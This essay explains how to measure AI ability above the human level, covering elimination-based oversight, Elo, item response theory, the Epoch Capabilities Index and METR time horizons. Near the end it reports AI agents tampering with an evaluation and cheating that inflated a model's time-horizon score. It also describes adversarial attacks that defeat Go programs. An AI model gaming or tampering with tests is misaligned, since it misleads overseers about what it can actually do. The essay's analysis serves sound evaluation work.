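Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them, but several experts can each rule out one possible answer. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness has nothing to do with the heart without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

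Suppose each of 500 cases has five possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty. For each case, the organisers ask one of five specialists, chosen at random, whether the diagnosis from their specialty is correct. The specialist says yes in about 100 cases, so the organisers learn the correct diagnosis. In the other 400, they learn only that one diagnosis is wrong.

The system chooses the ruled-out diagnosis in 32 of those 400 cases, or 8%. Some of the other 92% of its answers may also be wrong, because each case has four wrong diagnoses and only one is ruled out. The specialist is chosen at random, so each wrong diagnosis is equally likely to be the one ruled out, and a wrong answer matches it only a quarter of the time. The organisers can therefore multiply the 8% by four to estimate that about 32% of the answers are wrong and 68% are right.

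In general, with *K* options and a share *q* of cases in which the system picks the ruled-out answer:

accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*

Yin and colleagues write the same formula in terms of how often the system avoids the ruled-out answer. They checked the method on ordinary benchmarks with known answers and tried it on questions from finance and medicine.

Eliminations give a less precise estimate than full answers do. In the example, the standard error is 5.4 points for the 400 eliminations, compared with 2.3 points for 400 full answers. By their formula, matching the precision of full answers takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many eliminations, where *A* is the system's accuracy, or about 5.4 times as many here. Combining this estimate with one from the 100 cases in which the specialist said yes, and weighting each by its precision, reduces the standard error to about 3.5 points, which is quite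 good for 500 yes-or-no judgements.

The estimate depends on how the organisers choose the eliminations. If specialists could pick the cases themselves, they would tend to rule out the most obviously wrong diagnoses, which a decent system also avoids. If this halved *q* to 4%, the estimated accuracy would rise to 84% even though the system had not changed.

Specialists' mistakes lower the score more than errors in an ordinary answer key do. Suppose a system is 90% accurate, but specialists rule out the true answer in 2% of eliminations. The system usually chooses that answer, which counts as an error, and the formula multiplies each such error by four. The estimated accuracy falls to 83%, whereas a 2% error rate in an ordinary key would lower it by about two points.

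Someone also has to write a list of options that includes the right answer. Doctors can do this for many illnesses, but for a question at the edge of human knowledge, there may be no one who knows whether the right answer is on the list.

### Contradictions

A grader who knows nothing about a subject can still find contradictions in a system's answers. If a system gives an event a 70% chance of happening and, when asked another way, a 50% chance of not happening, at least one figure is off by 10 percentage points or more. Fluri and colleagues proposed in 2023 using such checks to evaluate systems that outperform people.

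Contradictions limit how high a system's accuracy can be. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each in two wordings that must have the same answer, and contradicts itself on 12. At least 12 of its 200 answers are wrong, so its accuracy is at most 94%. The check does not show which answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, or how many of the consistent answers are wrong.

Models fail simple versions of this test. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two research proposals, the models' stated probability of preferring one of them shifted by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger shifts tended to agree less with the researchers, so inconsistency can be a sign of poor judgement, although the two are not the same.

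The absence of contradictions is much weaker evidence. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 whether, by December 2025, researchers would show that certain drugs improve opioid pain relief in mice without worsening side effects. It answered no and, when asked for a date, predicted November 2029. The two answers were consistent, but the result appeared in December 2025, so both were wrong.

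A developer can also train a system to be consistent without making it more accurate. For example, a system that gives every event a 50% chance never contradicts itself on a question and its negation. So builders should use consistency checks only to lower their confidence in a system, never to raise its score.

### Waiting for events

Events can settle some questions that no expert can answer in advance. Wu and colleagues built the CUSP benchmark from 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. For each model, they focused on advances that came after its training data ended. They asked the model whether an advance would happen by a given date, which of several approaches would achieve it, when it would appear, and how the model itself would solve the problem.

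On CUSP, GPT-5.4, the newest of the six models tested, chose the right approach 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right about whether an advance would happen 49% of the time, and all six models scored between 45% and 53% on that question, close to chance. The dates it predicted were nine and a half months too late on average. These models are now well behind the leading ones, but how CUSP scored them is still instructive.

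The forecast dates are late partly because CUSP contains only advances that had appeared by March 2026. A guess of 2028 therefore always counts as too late, even for an advance that could easily have taken until then. The benchmark leaves out the advances for which 2028 would be too early. Someone who ignored the questions and always answered "February 2025" would be within 13 months of every event. LLaMA 3.3, the weakest model at choosing the right approach, had the best score on dates.

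The yes-or-no questions also depend on judgement. CUSP creates the questions whose answer is no by altering real findings. In the opioid example, the altered question was whether a method would show the same preference in the drugs' action without strengthening pain relief. Scientists rarely announce that they failed to find a result, so a "no" can mean that nobody has found it, nobody has looked, or the organisers missed the paper. An AI model checked the questions, and human reviewers who examined 200 events found that 94% of the yes-or-no questions it had approved were sound.

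For the open-ended task, Wu and colleagues had a model mark each proposed solution out of 10. GPT-5.4 scored 5.0 overall but only 3.3 for resemblance to the method that scientists used. A proposal with a low mark for resemblance might still have worked, because there may be several ways to solve the problem and only one has been tested.

Builders who avoid these problems by recording forecasts in advance need many questions. Distinguishing a forecaster who is right 55% of the time from one who guesses takes about 400 yes-or-no questions, even if the gap only has to be two standard errors. Builders also have to wait for the questions to settle, and if that takes two years, the results will describe a system that few people still use. Testing on past events gives an immediate score, but the organisers then have to keep the outcomes out of the system's training data and web searches.

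## Choosing a scale that does not stop at the human level

A system's score is usually the percentage of its answers that graders mark correct. This measure works well in the middle of its range but gives little information near the top, where systems that have passed human ability tend to score.

### Why percentages lose information near the top

Suppose system A gets one question in 50 wrong and system B one in 500, so they score 98% and 99.8%. B makes a tenth as many mistakes, but its lead is only 1.8 points, the same as the gap between 50% and 51.8%, which hardly anyone would notice in practice. On a test of 200 questions, A would get about four wrong and B usually none. A third system that got one question in 5,000 wrong would usually get the same score as B.

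Odds show the difference better. A gets 49 questions right for every one it gets wrong, and B gets 499. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, rises by 2.3 from A to B, but by only 0.07 for the same 1.8-point gain from 50% to 51.8%. Log-odds have no upper limit, and Elo ratings, item response theory and METR's time horizon all use them in some form. But a system that makes no mistakes on a test has infinite odds, so the builder has to measure it with something harder, such as a stronger opponent or a longer task.

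Even in the middle of the range, a percentage score depends on the questions as much as on the test-taker. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4.

### Elo ratings and chains of opponents

The physicist Arpad Elo designed a rating system for chess that uses only the results of games between players. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

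1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The expected score is 50% for equal players, 76% for a player with a 200-point lead, 91% with a 400-point lead and 99% with an 800-point lead. After each game, a player's rating changes by *K* × (actual score − expected score), where *K* controls how quickly ratings move. With *K* = 20, a player who leads by 400 points gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat.

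The formula does not refer to people, so programs' ratings can keep rising after the programs surpass people. But adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction, because only the differences between ratings have meaning. A program's rating is therefore comparable with a person's only if a chain of games connects the two.

DeepMind's Go programs show how such a chain works. In 2016, AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 fast online games in a row against professionals. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, gives ratings of 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, 4,858 for Master and 5,185 for Zero. Zero earned its rating by playing other programs. It beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 and Master 89–11.

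The last link is well supported, since a lead of 327 points predicts a score of 87% and Zero scored 89%. The link to people is much less certain. A 4–1 result is consistent with any winning chance from about 28% to 99%, so by itself it places AlphaGo Lee anywhere from 160 points below Lee Sedol to 900 above. Master's 60 wins are better evidence, since they imply a lead of at least about 515 points over its average opponent in games of that kind. We can safely conclude that Zero was stronger than the best professionals, but the estimate of its lead depends mostly on games between machines. DeepMind's paper included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in its calculation because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo were unrealistically high.

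Chess ratings have the same weakness. Serious matches between leading players and leading programs mostly ended in the 2000s, so today's programs are compared with grandmasters of that period through a chain of many older programs. If each link overstated the newer program's lead by 50 points, six links would add 300 points, without any games against people to confirm them.

A chain also assumes that one number describes a player's strength against every opponent. This assumption can fail badly, since simple strategies have defeated a top-rated Go program. Elo also has its own ceiling at perfect play. Two chess programs that never make a losing mistake would presumably draw every game against each other and receive the same rating.

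Elo ratings also work for answers that judges compare in pairs. Artificial Analysis uses them this way for AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office-style tasks that makes up 15% of its main index. Most of the other parts use pass rates or accuracy. An Elo rating has no fixed zero or maximum, so it must be converted before it can be averaged with percentages, and the choice of conversion affects how much a given improvement adds to the index. A deeper difference from chess is that a judge, rather than the rules, decides who won. If two reports are both better than the judge could write, the ratings may show only which one the judge preferred.

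### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory replaces the opponent with a question. Psychologists and educational testers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. The chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. With *a* = 1, a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%. Elo ratings use the same curve, and one unit of *θ* corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

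The theory also shows why easy questions are nearly useless for measuring strong systems. The information a question gives about ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). With *a* = 1, that is 0.25 for a question the system answers correctly half the time and 0.0099 for one it answers correctly 99% of the time. A builder could measure ability with a standard error of 0.2 using 100 questions of the first kind, but would need about 2,500 of the second.

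The scale doesn't require human scores, because the answers of other AI systems can establish how difficult a question is. A question that every person fails can still separate two systems if one answers it correctly 30% of the time and the other 60%. But wrong answer keys distort this scale more than they distort a simple percentage. If a wrong key causes a very able system to be marked wrong on an easy question, the formula treats that result as very unlikely, and the estimate of the system's ability falls sharply.

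The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks by estimating each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how steeply scores on each benchmark rise with capability. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and it works as long as enough models have been tested on more than one benchmark.

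For example, suppose an old model scores 88% on benchmark X and 27% on benchmark Y. If both curves have a slope of 1, the model is 2 units above X's difficulty and 1 unit below Y's, so Y is 3 units harder. A new model that was never tested on X scores 73% on Y, which puts it 1 unit above Y's difficulty. It is therefore 4 units above X's, and its expected score on X is 98%. Both models are now on one scale, although X is too easy to measure the new model well and the comparison between them depends entirely on their Y scores.

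Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI rescales raw scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and the highest valid score counts as 1. On a four-option test, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 0.5. The same rule corrects for known errors in an answer key, such as those in the first version of FrontierMath, but not for undiscovered errors.

Epoch AI sets the units of the index by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting. An ECI of 170 therefore has no meaning by itself, and is best read with Epoch AI's chart, which converts each value into the expected score on every benchmark. The essay on y-axes compares ECI to IQ because, in both, whether two ten-point steps count as equal depends more on the statistical model than on anything in the world.

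A single number can also make it hard to tell what kind of ability is increasing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed leaderboard results for openly available models and found that the usual way of extracting a general ability from the scores produced a dominant factor that appeared to stand mostly for model size. Kearns did not test ECI, and the models were much weaker than today's. But any such index could have the same problem, because a number that predicts many scores well may not correspond to one ability.

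People are hard to place on the index because models and people find different things difficult, as the furniture test showed. A person's ECI would depend heavily on which benchmarks they took. ECI is therefore useful for comparing AI models released years apart, but it is a poor measure of how far a model is above a human expert.

### Optimisation tasks with no fixed maximum

A builder can avoid estimating abilities by measuring something with its own units, such as running time. Epoch AI recommends three such benchmarks, each with a human reference.

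ALE-Bench uses problems from Japanese programming contests, such as planning delivery routes or factory schedules, for which nobody knows the best possible answer. Contestants write programs that find the best solutions they can. In December 2025, Sakana AI, which helped create the benchmark, entered its agent in a live contest, and the agent finished ahead of all the human entrants. A rank can't improve beyond first place, so only the contest score can show further progress.

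AlgoTune measures how much systems can speed up more than 150 numerical programs without changing their results. In the 2025 paper that introduced it, the first agent made them 1.72 times as fast on average. The reference programs mostly call standard software libraries, so beating them shows that a system improved on widely used code. This is a lesser achievement than beating a specialist who had spent a week on the same program.

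In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours and one graphics processor to train small language models to do better on a set of tests. The human reference is 51.1%, the average score of the versions that the models' developers released. The best agent in the introductory paper, from early 2026, reached 23.2%. The comparison favors the developers, who had far more time and computing power. The final score is an average percentage, so it cannot exceed 100%, though such small models are unlikely to get near that.

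These results come from models well behind today's, and are more useful for seeing how the scales work than for judging current ability.

One very large speedup can dominate an ordinary average across tasks. If an agent makes one program 100 times as fast and leaves nine others unchanged, the average speedup is 10.9. But if each program originally took a minute, the total time falls only from 10 minutes to about 9, a speedup of 1.11. AlgoTune avoids this problem by using the harmonic mean, which is also 1.11 here.

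Valuing an extra gain is harder. METR has proposed pricing it by what people would charge for the same improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500.

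METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation between runs. METR calls the budget at which AI and people achieve equal gains the "expenditure horizon". AI achieves more than people for the same spending only below this budget. METR's estimates of it ranged from $0 to $3,300.

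This is a sensible way to compare AI with people while people are still competing, though METR stresses that the human price is very uncertain. That price also doesn't measure what the gain is worth to a user. A 1% saving is about a second on a two-minute run, but $1 million on a $100 million training run. Once no person can improve on a record at any price, there is no human cost to compare, so the builder can report the raw quantity and let users apply their own prices.

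### Task length in human working time

METR's time horizon expresses ability as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a stated chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and its chart of rising horizons became one of the best known in AI. The estimate takes three steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes:

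1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If two people take one hour and four hours, it is two hours.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times, with a program marking the result.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task.

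A March 2026 note from METR (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

*h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is 2 hours and the 95% horizon is about 25 minutes. A headline about "eight-hour tasks" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the success rate.

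The AI is usually several times faster than people on tasks that it completes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the AI works. Tasks as long as the 50% horizon also vary in difficulty for the AI, so it doesn't have an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

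On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold per year. The original estimate in 2025 was a doubling every seven months.

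### When the tasks outgrow the people

The suite that METR used until the update shows how this scale fails. In January, METR (2026) reported that 31 of its 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, and that it had timed people on only five of those and estimated the other lengths. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five tasks were that long, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

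Five tasks are too few for a tighter estimate. A system that solved all five might have a true success rate of 55% or 99% on tasks of that kind. Its horizon would be just above 16 hours at 55%, but could be many times longer at 99%. By the logic of item response theory, short tasks hardly help because the system almost always solves them. Longer tasks help more. When METR increased the number of tasks over eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

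*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92. METR also bases its human times only on successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28–47%.

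The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies all the times by the same factor shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR gave the longest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

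Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a method that does not assume they are. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody can know whether the relationship between human time and difficulty changes again above 16 hours without more tasks of that length.

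Timing people on such tasks soon takes a great deal of skilled work. Thirty tasks of 40 hours each, with four people attempting each one, would take 4,800 hours. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, next year's suite would take 48,000 hours, or about 24 years of full-time work for one person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the tasks METR added in November as "estimated" to take people far longer, so the new figures probably depend on estimates too.

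The update also included tasks that require judgement. METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a week applies to self-contained tasks whose results a program can check, and the horizon for other work may be very different.

Companies' own data support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to these two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks, and at nine minutes for Google. Naam concludes that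 METR-style horizons are 33 to 41 times too long for real work.

The gap is real, but those multiples are less certain than they look. Naam had no measured METR horizon for the comparison, so he extrapolated one from ECI using a rule of thumb that five ECI points double the 80% horizon. OpenAI's staff also know their own projects well, while METR's testers come to each task new and take longer, so the same task counts as more hours in METR's data. Even so, a manager deciding what to delegate should trust success rates from similar work over METR's chart.

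The time horizon can show that a system does long tasks that people can also do, but it cannot measure performance on tasks that no person can complete. Those tasks have no human completion time, and a larger budget would not provide one. For unsolved problems, such as those in FrontierMath: Open Problems, the only substitute is a guess at how long a person would need.

### Matching the scale to the purpose

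| Purpose | Suitable scale | What a step means above the human level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a product against a fixed requirement | Percentage correct, or the error rate | One mistake fewer per hundred questions | It can't separate systems near the ceiling |
| Rank systems that can compete directly | Elo rating | 400 points more means an expected score of 91% | Only a chain of games connects the top ratings to people |
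| Choose questions that separate strong systems | Item response theory | With *a* = 1, one unit raises a 50% chance of success to 73% | It needs questions close to the systems' ability |
| Compare AI models that took different tests | Epoch Capabilities Index | Higher expected scores on the included benchmarks | Points have no meaning outside those benchmarks |
| Show how far a system has improved on a human result | The raw quantity, such as seconds or cost | A saving that users can price for themselves | The human reference may be weak |
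| Relate AI ability to human work | Time horizon, with its success rate | Twice the horizon means success on tasks that take people twice as long | It needs people who can finish the tasks and be timed |

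## Judging whether a high score shows more than human ability

When a company announces that its AI system has outscored human experts, a reader should first ask whether the answer key is sound and the human panel large enough. Even if both are, the score may show less than the company claims, because the test may measure a narrower ability or the system may have had an advantage that the people lacked. Five further questions help to work out what the score supports.

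### Does the test measure the ability in the claim?

Psychologists can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so they infer it from people's answers to a questionnaire. A questionnaire has construct validity if it reflects the trait it is supposed to measure. Kearns applies the same idea to AI benchmarks. People mostly care about a system's score on a particular set of mathematics problems as evidence of whether it can do mathematics, because they may want it to file their taxes or price their insurance.

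A model's score on Humanity's Last Exam can differ from the ability it is meant to measure. According to Fortune (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that once models scored over 50%, it would be safe to say that humans had met their match in this respect. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 53% on one public leaderboard, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*.

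A system that answers half of the exam's questions almost certainly has broader knowledge than any one person, since no one knows enough anatomy, Biblical Hebrew and category theory to do that alone. The score is much weaker evidence of expertise, because the total hides differences between subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. A system that answered 80% of the mathematics questions and 30% of the others would score 50.5% overall, and specialists in every other subject might still be far ahead of it. The exam's makers themselves limit claims of expertise to closed questions.

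Riemer and Peter (2026) argue more generally, in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, that passing a test doesn't show the same thing about an AI system as about a person. A bar exam helps predict whether a person will be a competent lawyer, because the understanding that people need to pass it carries over to the job. An AI system might pass by producing correct-looking answers and still be unable to counsel a nervous client. They also argue that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally different, and that developers train models specifically to do well on benchmarks, so a higher score means only that a model has become better at that kind of question.

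Riemer and Peter are right about the bar exam, because evidence that a test predicts how people will perform doesn't show that it predicts how AI will. The claim about cramming goes too far, since nobody can cram for a problem that has no known solution, and AI systems solved hundreds of those in 2026. The difference between human and machine intelligence also matters less than Riemer and Peter suggest. They compare AI systems to a calculator, which doesn't understand mathematics. But a calculator is still better at arithmetic than any person, and a claim about performance requires only that it be better.

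A reader can test construct validity by checking whether the score predicts anything else. Suppose a developer says an algebra test measures mathematical ability in general. Models that do well on it should also do well on geometry and statistics tests that other people wrote. But the algebra scores might predict the geometry scores only because larger models do better at both.

Kearns built a statistical model to separate an AI system's size from its abilities. Size helps to predict abilities, and abilities predict scores, with an allowance for measurement error. When fitted to leaderboard results, the model described the scores better than a standard method from psychology that ignores size. It also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than a method from computer science that ignores measurement error. This is a modest success with fairly weak AI systems, but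 it gives a usable standard that a score is evidence of an ability if it makes predictions about new tasks more accurate than they would be from size alone.

For a claim about a job, the best new tasks still come from that job. Riemer and Peter point to GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark made of real work products such as project documents and data analyses.

### Does the ability hold up against an opponent?

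A score is a system's average performance on the questions or opponents it was tested on. Someone trying to make the system fail will look for its worst cases, where it can perform far below that average.

The best-documented example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. During training they could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights.

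Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without searching ahead. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, which worked because of how the rules for computer Go count territory. A sceptic could fairly call this a technicality. The researchers then added a simple rule that stopped KataGo from ending games early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

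They repeated the attack on the repaired program. The new adversary took about 14% as much computing power to train as KataGo had, and it won by playing Go, though in a strange way. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning was above 99%, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture. The trick also worked on KataGo without the repair:

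| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that at 4,096 steps, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

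The adversary is a poor Go player. Amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single rating can describe players who form a loop like this.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without any help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. The researcher even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

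In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary could hardly win a game. But after more training against the improved program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. KataGo's developers had kept adding ring positions to its training, but a new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps. Another adversary found a different weakness in the December 2023 version, getting it to give away two stones for no reason. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 steps, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

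For the next defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 steps. Lastly, they replaced the kind of neural network that all the affected programs shared. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the resulting program was just short of superhuman and was still vulnerable to the original ring attack.

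David Wu, who created KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples. Wu still considers the underlying research problem unsolved. People usually grasp the idea after a few examples, while a network seems to need examples of almost every variation, and there are too many to cover.

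These experiments suggest that anyone checking a claim that a system is robust should give attackers a copy of the finished system, let them look for new weaknesses, and report how much effort the attackers put in. Repeating an old attack isn't enough, because each repaired version of KataGo passed that test and then lost to a retrained adversary.

This check matters when other people or programs gain from the system's mistakes, such as when it detects fraud, defends a network or grades other systems' answers. Some claims don't need it, such as the claim that a proof is correct, because an opponent can't make a correct proof wrong.

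### Is the system reliable on easy tasks?

A system that outscores experts on hard questions may still fail at things that almost anyone can do. Expert work includes many easy steps, and a user who delegates the work delegates those steps as well.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured this with 544 simple prompts. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants.

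The usual measure, pass@1, is the share of single attempts that succeed. The stricter measure, family pass⁴, counts a family as passed only if the model succeeds consistently across repeated runs and closely related prompts. A third, family pass@4, counts a family as passed if the model succeeds at least once.

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Single attempts that succeed (pass@1) | 96–98% |
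| Families with at least one success (family pass@4) | 100% |
| Families with consistent success (family pass⁴) | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

The best model was therefore inconsistent on about ten of the 136 families, and the top five averaged about nineteen. Since all five succeeded at least once in every family, these failures look more like lapses than missing abilities. Among all 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

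The stricter measure can reveal differences between systems that have the same accuracy on single answers. Suppose credit for a family requires four correct answers, and two systems each get 97% of single answers right. System A makes its mistakes at random, so it gets all four answers right in 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of families. System B always fails on the same 3% of families and never fails on the rest, so it scores 97%. Users can learn which tasks not to give system B, but they have to check all of system A's answers because its mistakes are random.

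Humanity's First Exam probably makes the leading models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four runs. They also required "shock value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd in such a capable system. The benchmark therefore collects known weak spots, and the models would almost certainly fail less often on a random sample of simple requests.

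The failures were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. This weakness matters for a company's claim of superhuman performance in reading medical scans, but has little bearing on a claim about proving theorems.

To check a particular claim, a tester can write easy questions from the same field, vary each one slightly and run the system on all of them several times. People should take the same questions under the same rule, because they also make simple mistakes when they are tired. A system with a few lapses may still be more consistent than the people it would replace.

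### Did the developer or the system have privileged access?

A high score means little if the system was trained on the answers. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their solutions in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because models learn from huge collections of web pages, and people discuss published tests online.

Researchers can look for contamination by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, drastically changed models' scores. A pupil who can work out how many apples Anna has left can do the same for Omar. If a model can't, it may have memorised the original question, or it may be overly sensitive to wording. Either would weaken a claim that it has mastered arithmetic.

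Developers sometimes have undisclosed access to a benchmark. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where other leading models had scored below 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reports that contributing mathematicians had not known about the link. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier.

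OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI owns them and has the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set. OpenAI said that it had not trained o3 on the problems or used them to guide its development. Outsiders could not confirm this, and Epoch AI could not yet check the score independently because it had not finished the held-out set.

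Epoch's safeguards are still useful. Epoch is allowed to test any model and publish the results, and it can compare a model's scores on the problems OpenAI has with its scores on the held-out ones. If OpenAI's access helped a model, that model should do worse on the held-out problems, provided the two sets are equally difficult. Epoch can check the difficulty by testing other developers' models, which should show no such drop if the sets are equally difficult.

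This comparison can reveal wholesale memorisation with a small held-out set, but it needs a fairly large one to detect a modest advantage on problems the developer has seen. Suppose a model solves 80% of 250 problems that its developer has seen and 70% of 50 held-out problems. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. With about 110 held-out problems, a gap of that size would be twice its standard error.

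AI systems can also interfere with a test while taking it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, found that OpenAI's agents had tampered with an evaluation.

Cheating can greatly change a score. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The higher estimate is outside the range that METR considers reliable.

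The lower figure is safer for a claim about ability. It may be too low, because a system that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, but the higher figure includes credit for work the system didn't do. A developer who reports a record score should say how many attempts involved cheating and how the graders counted them, and should let someone outside the company read a sample of the records.

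### Were the budget, tools and attempts fair?

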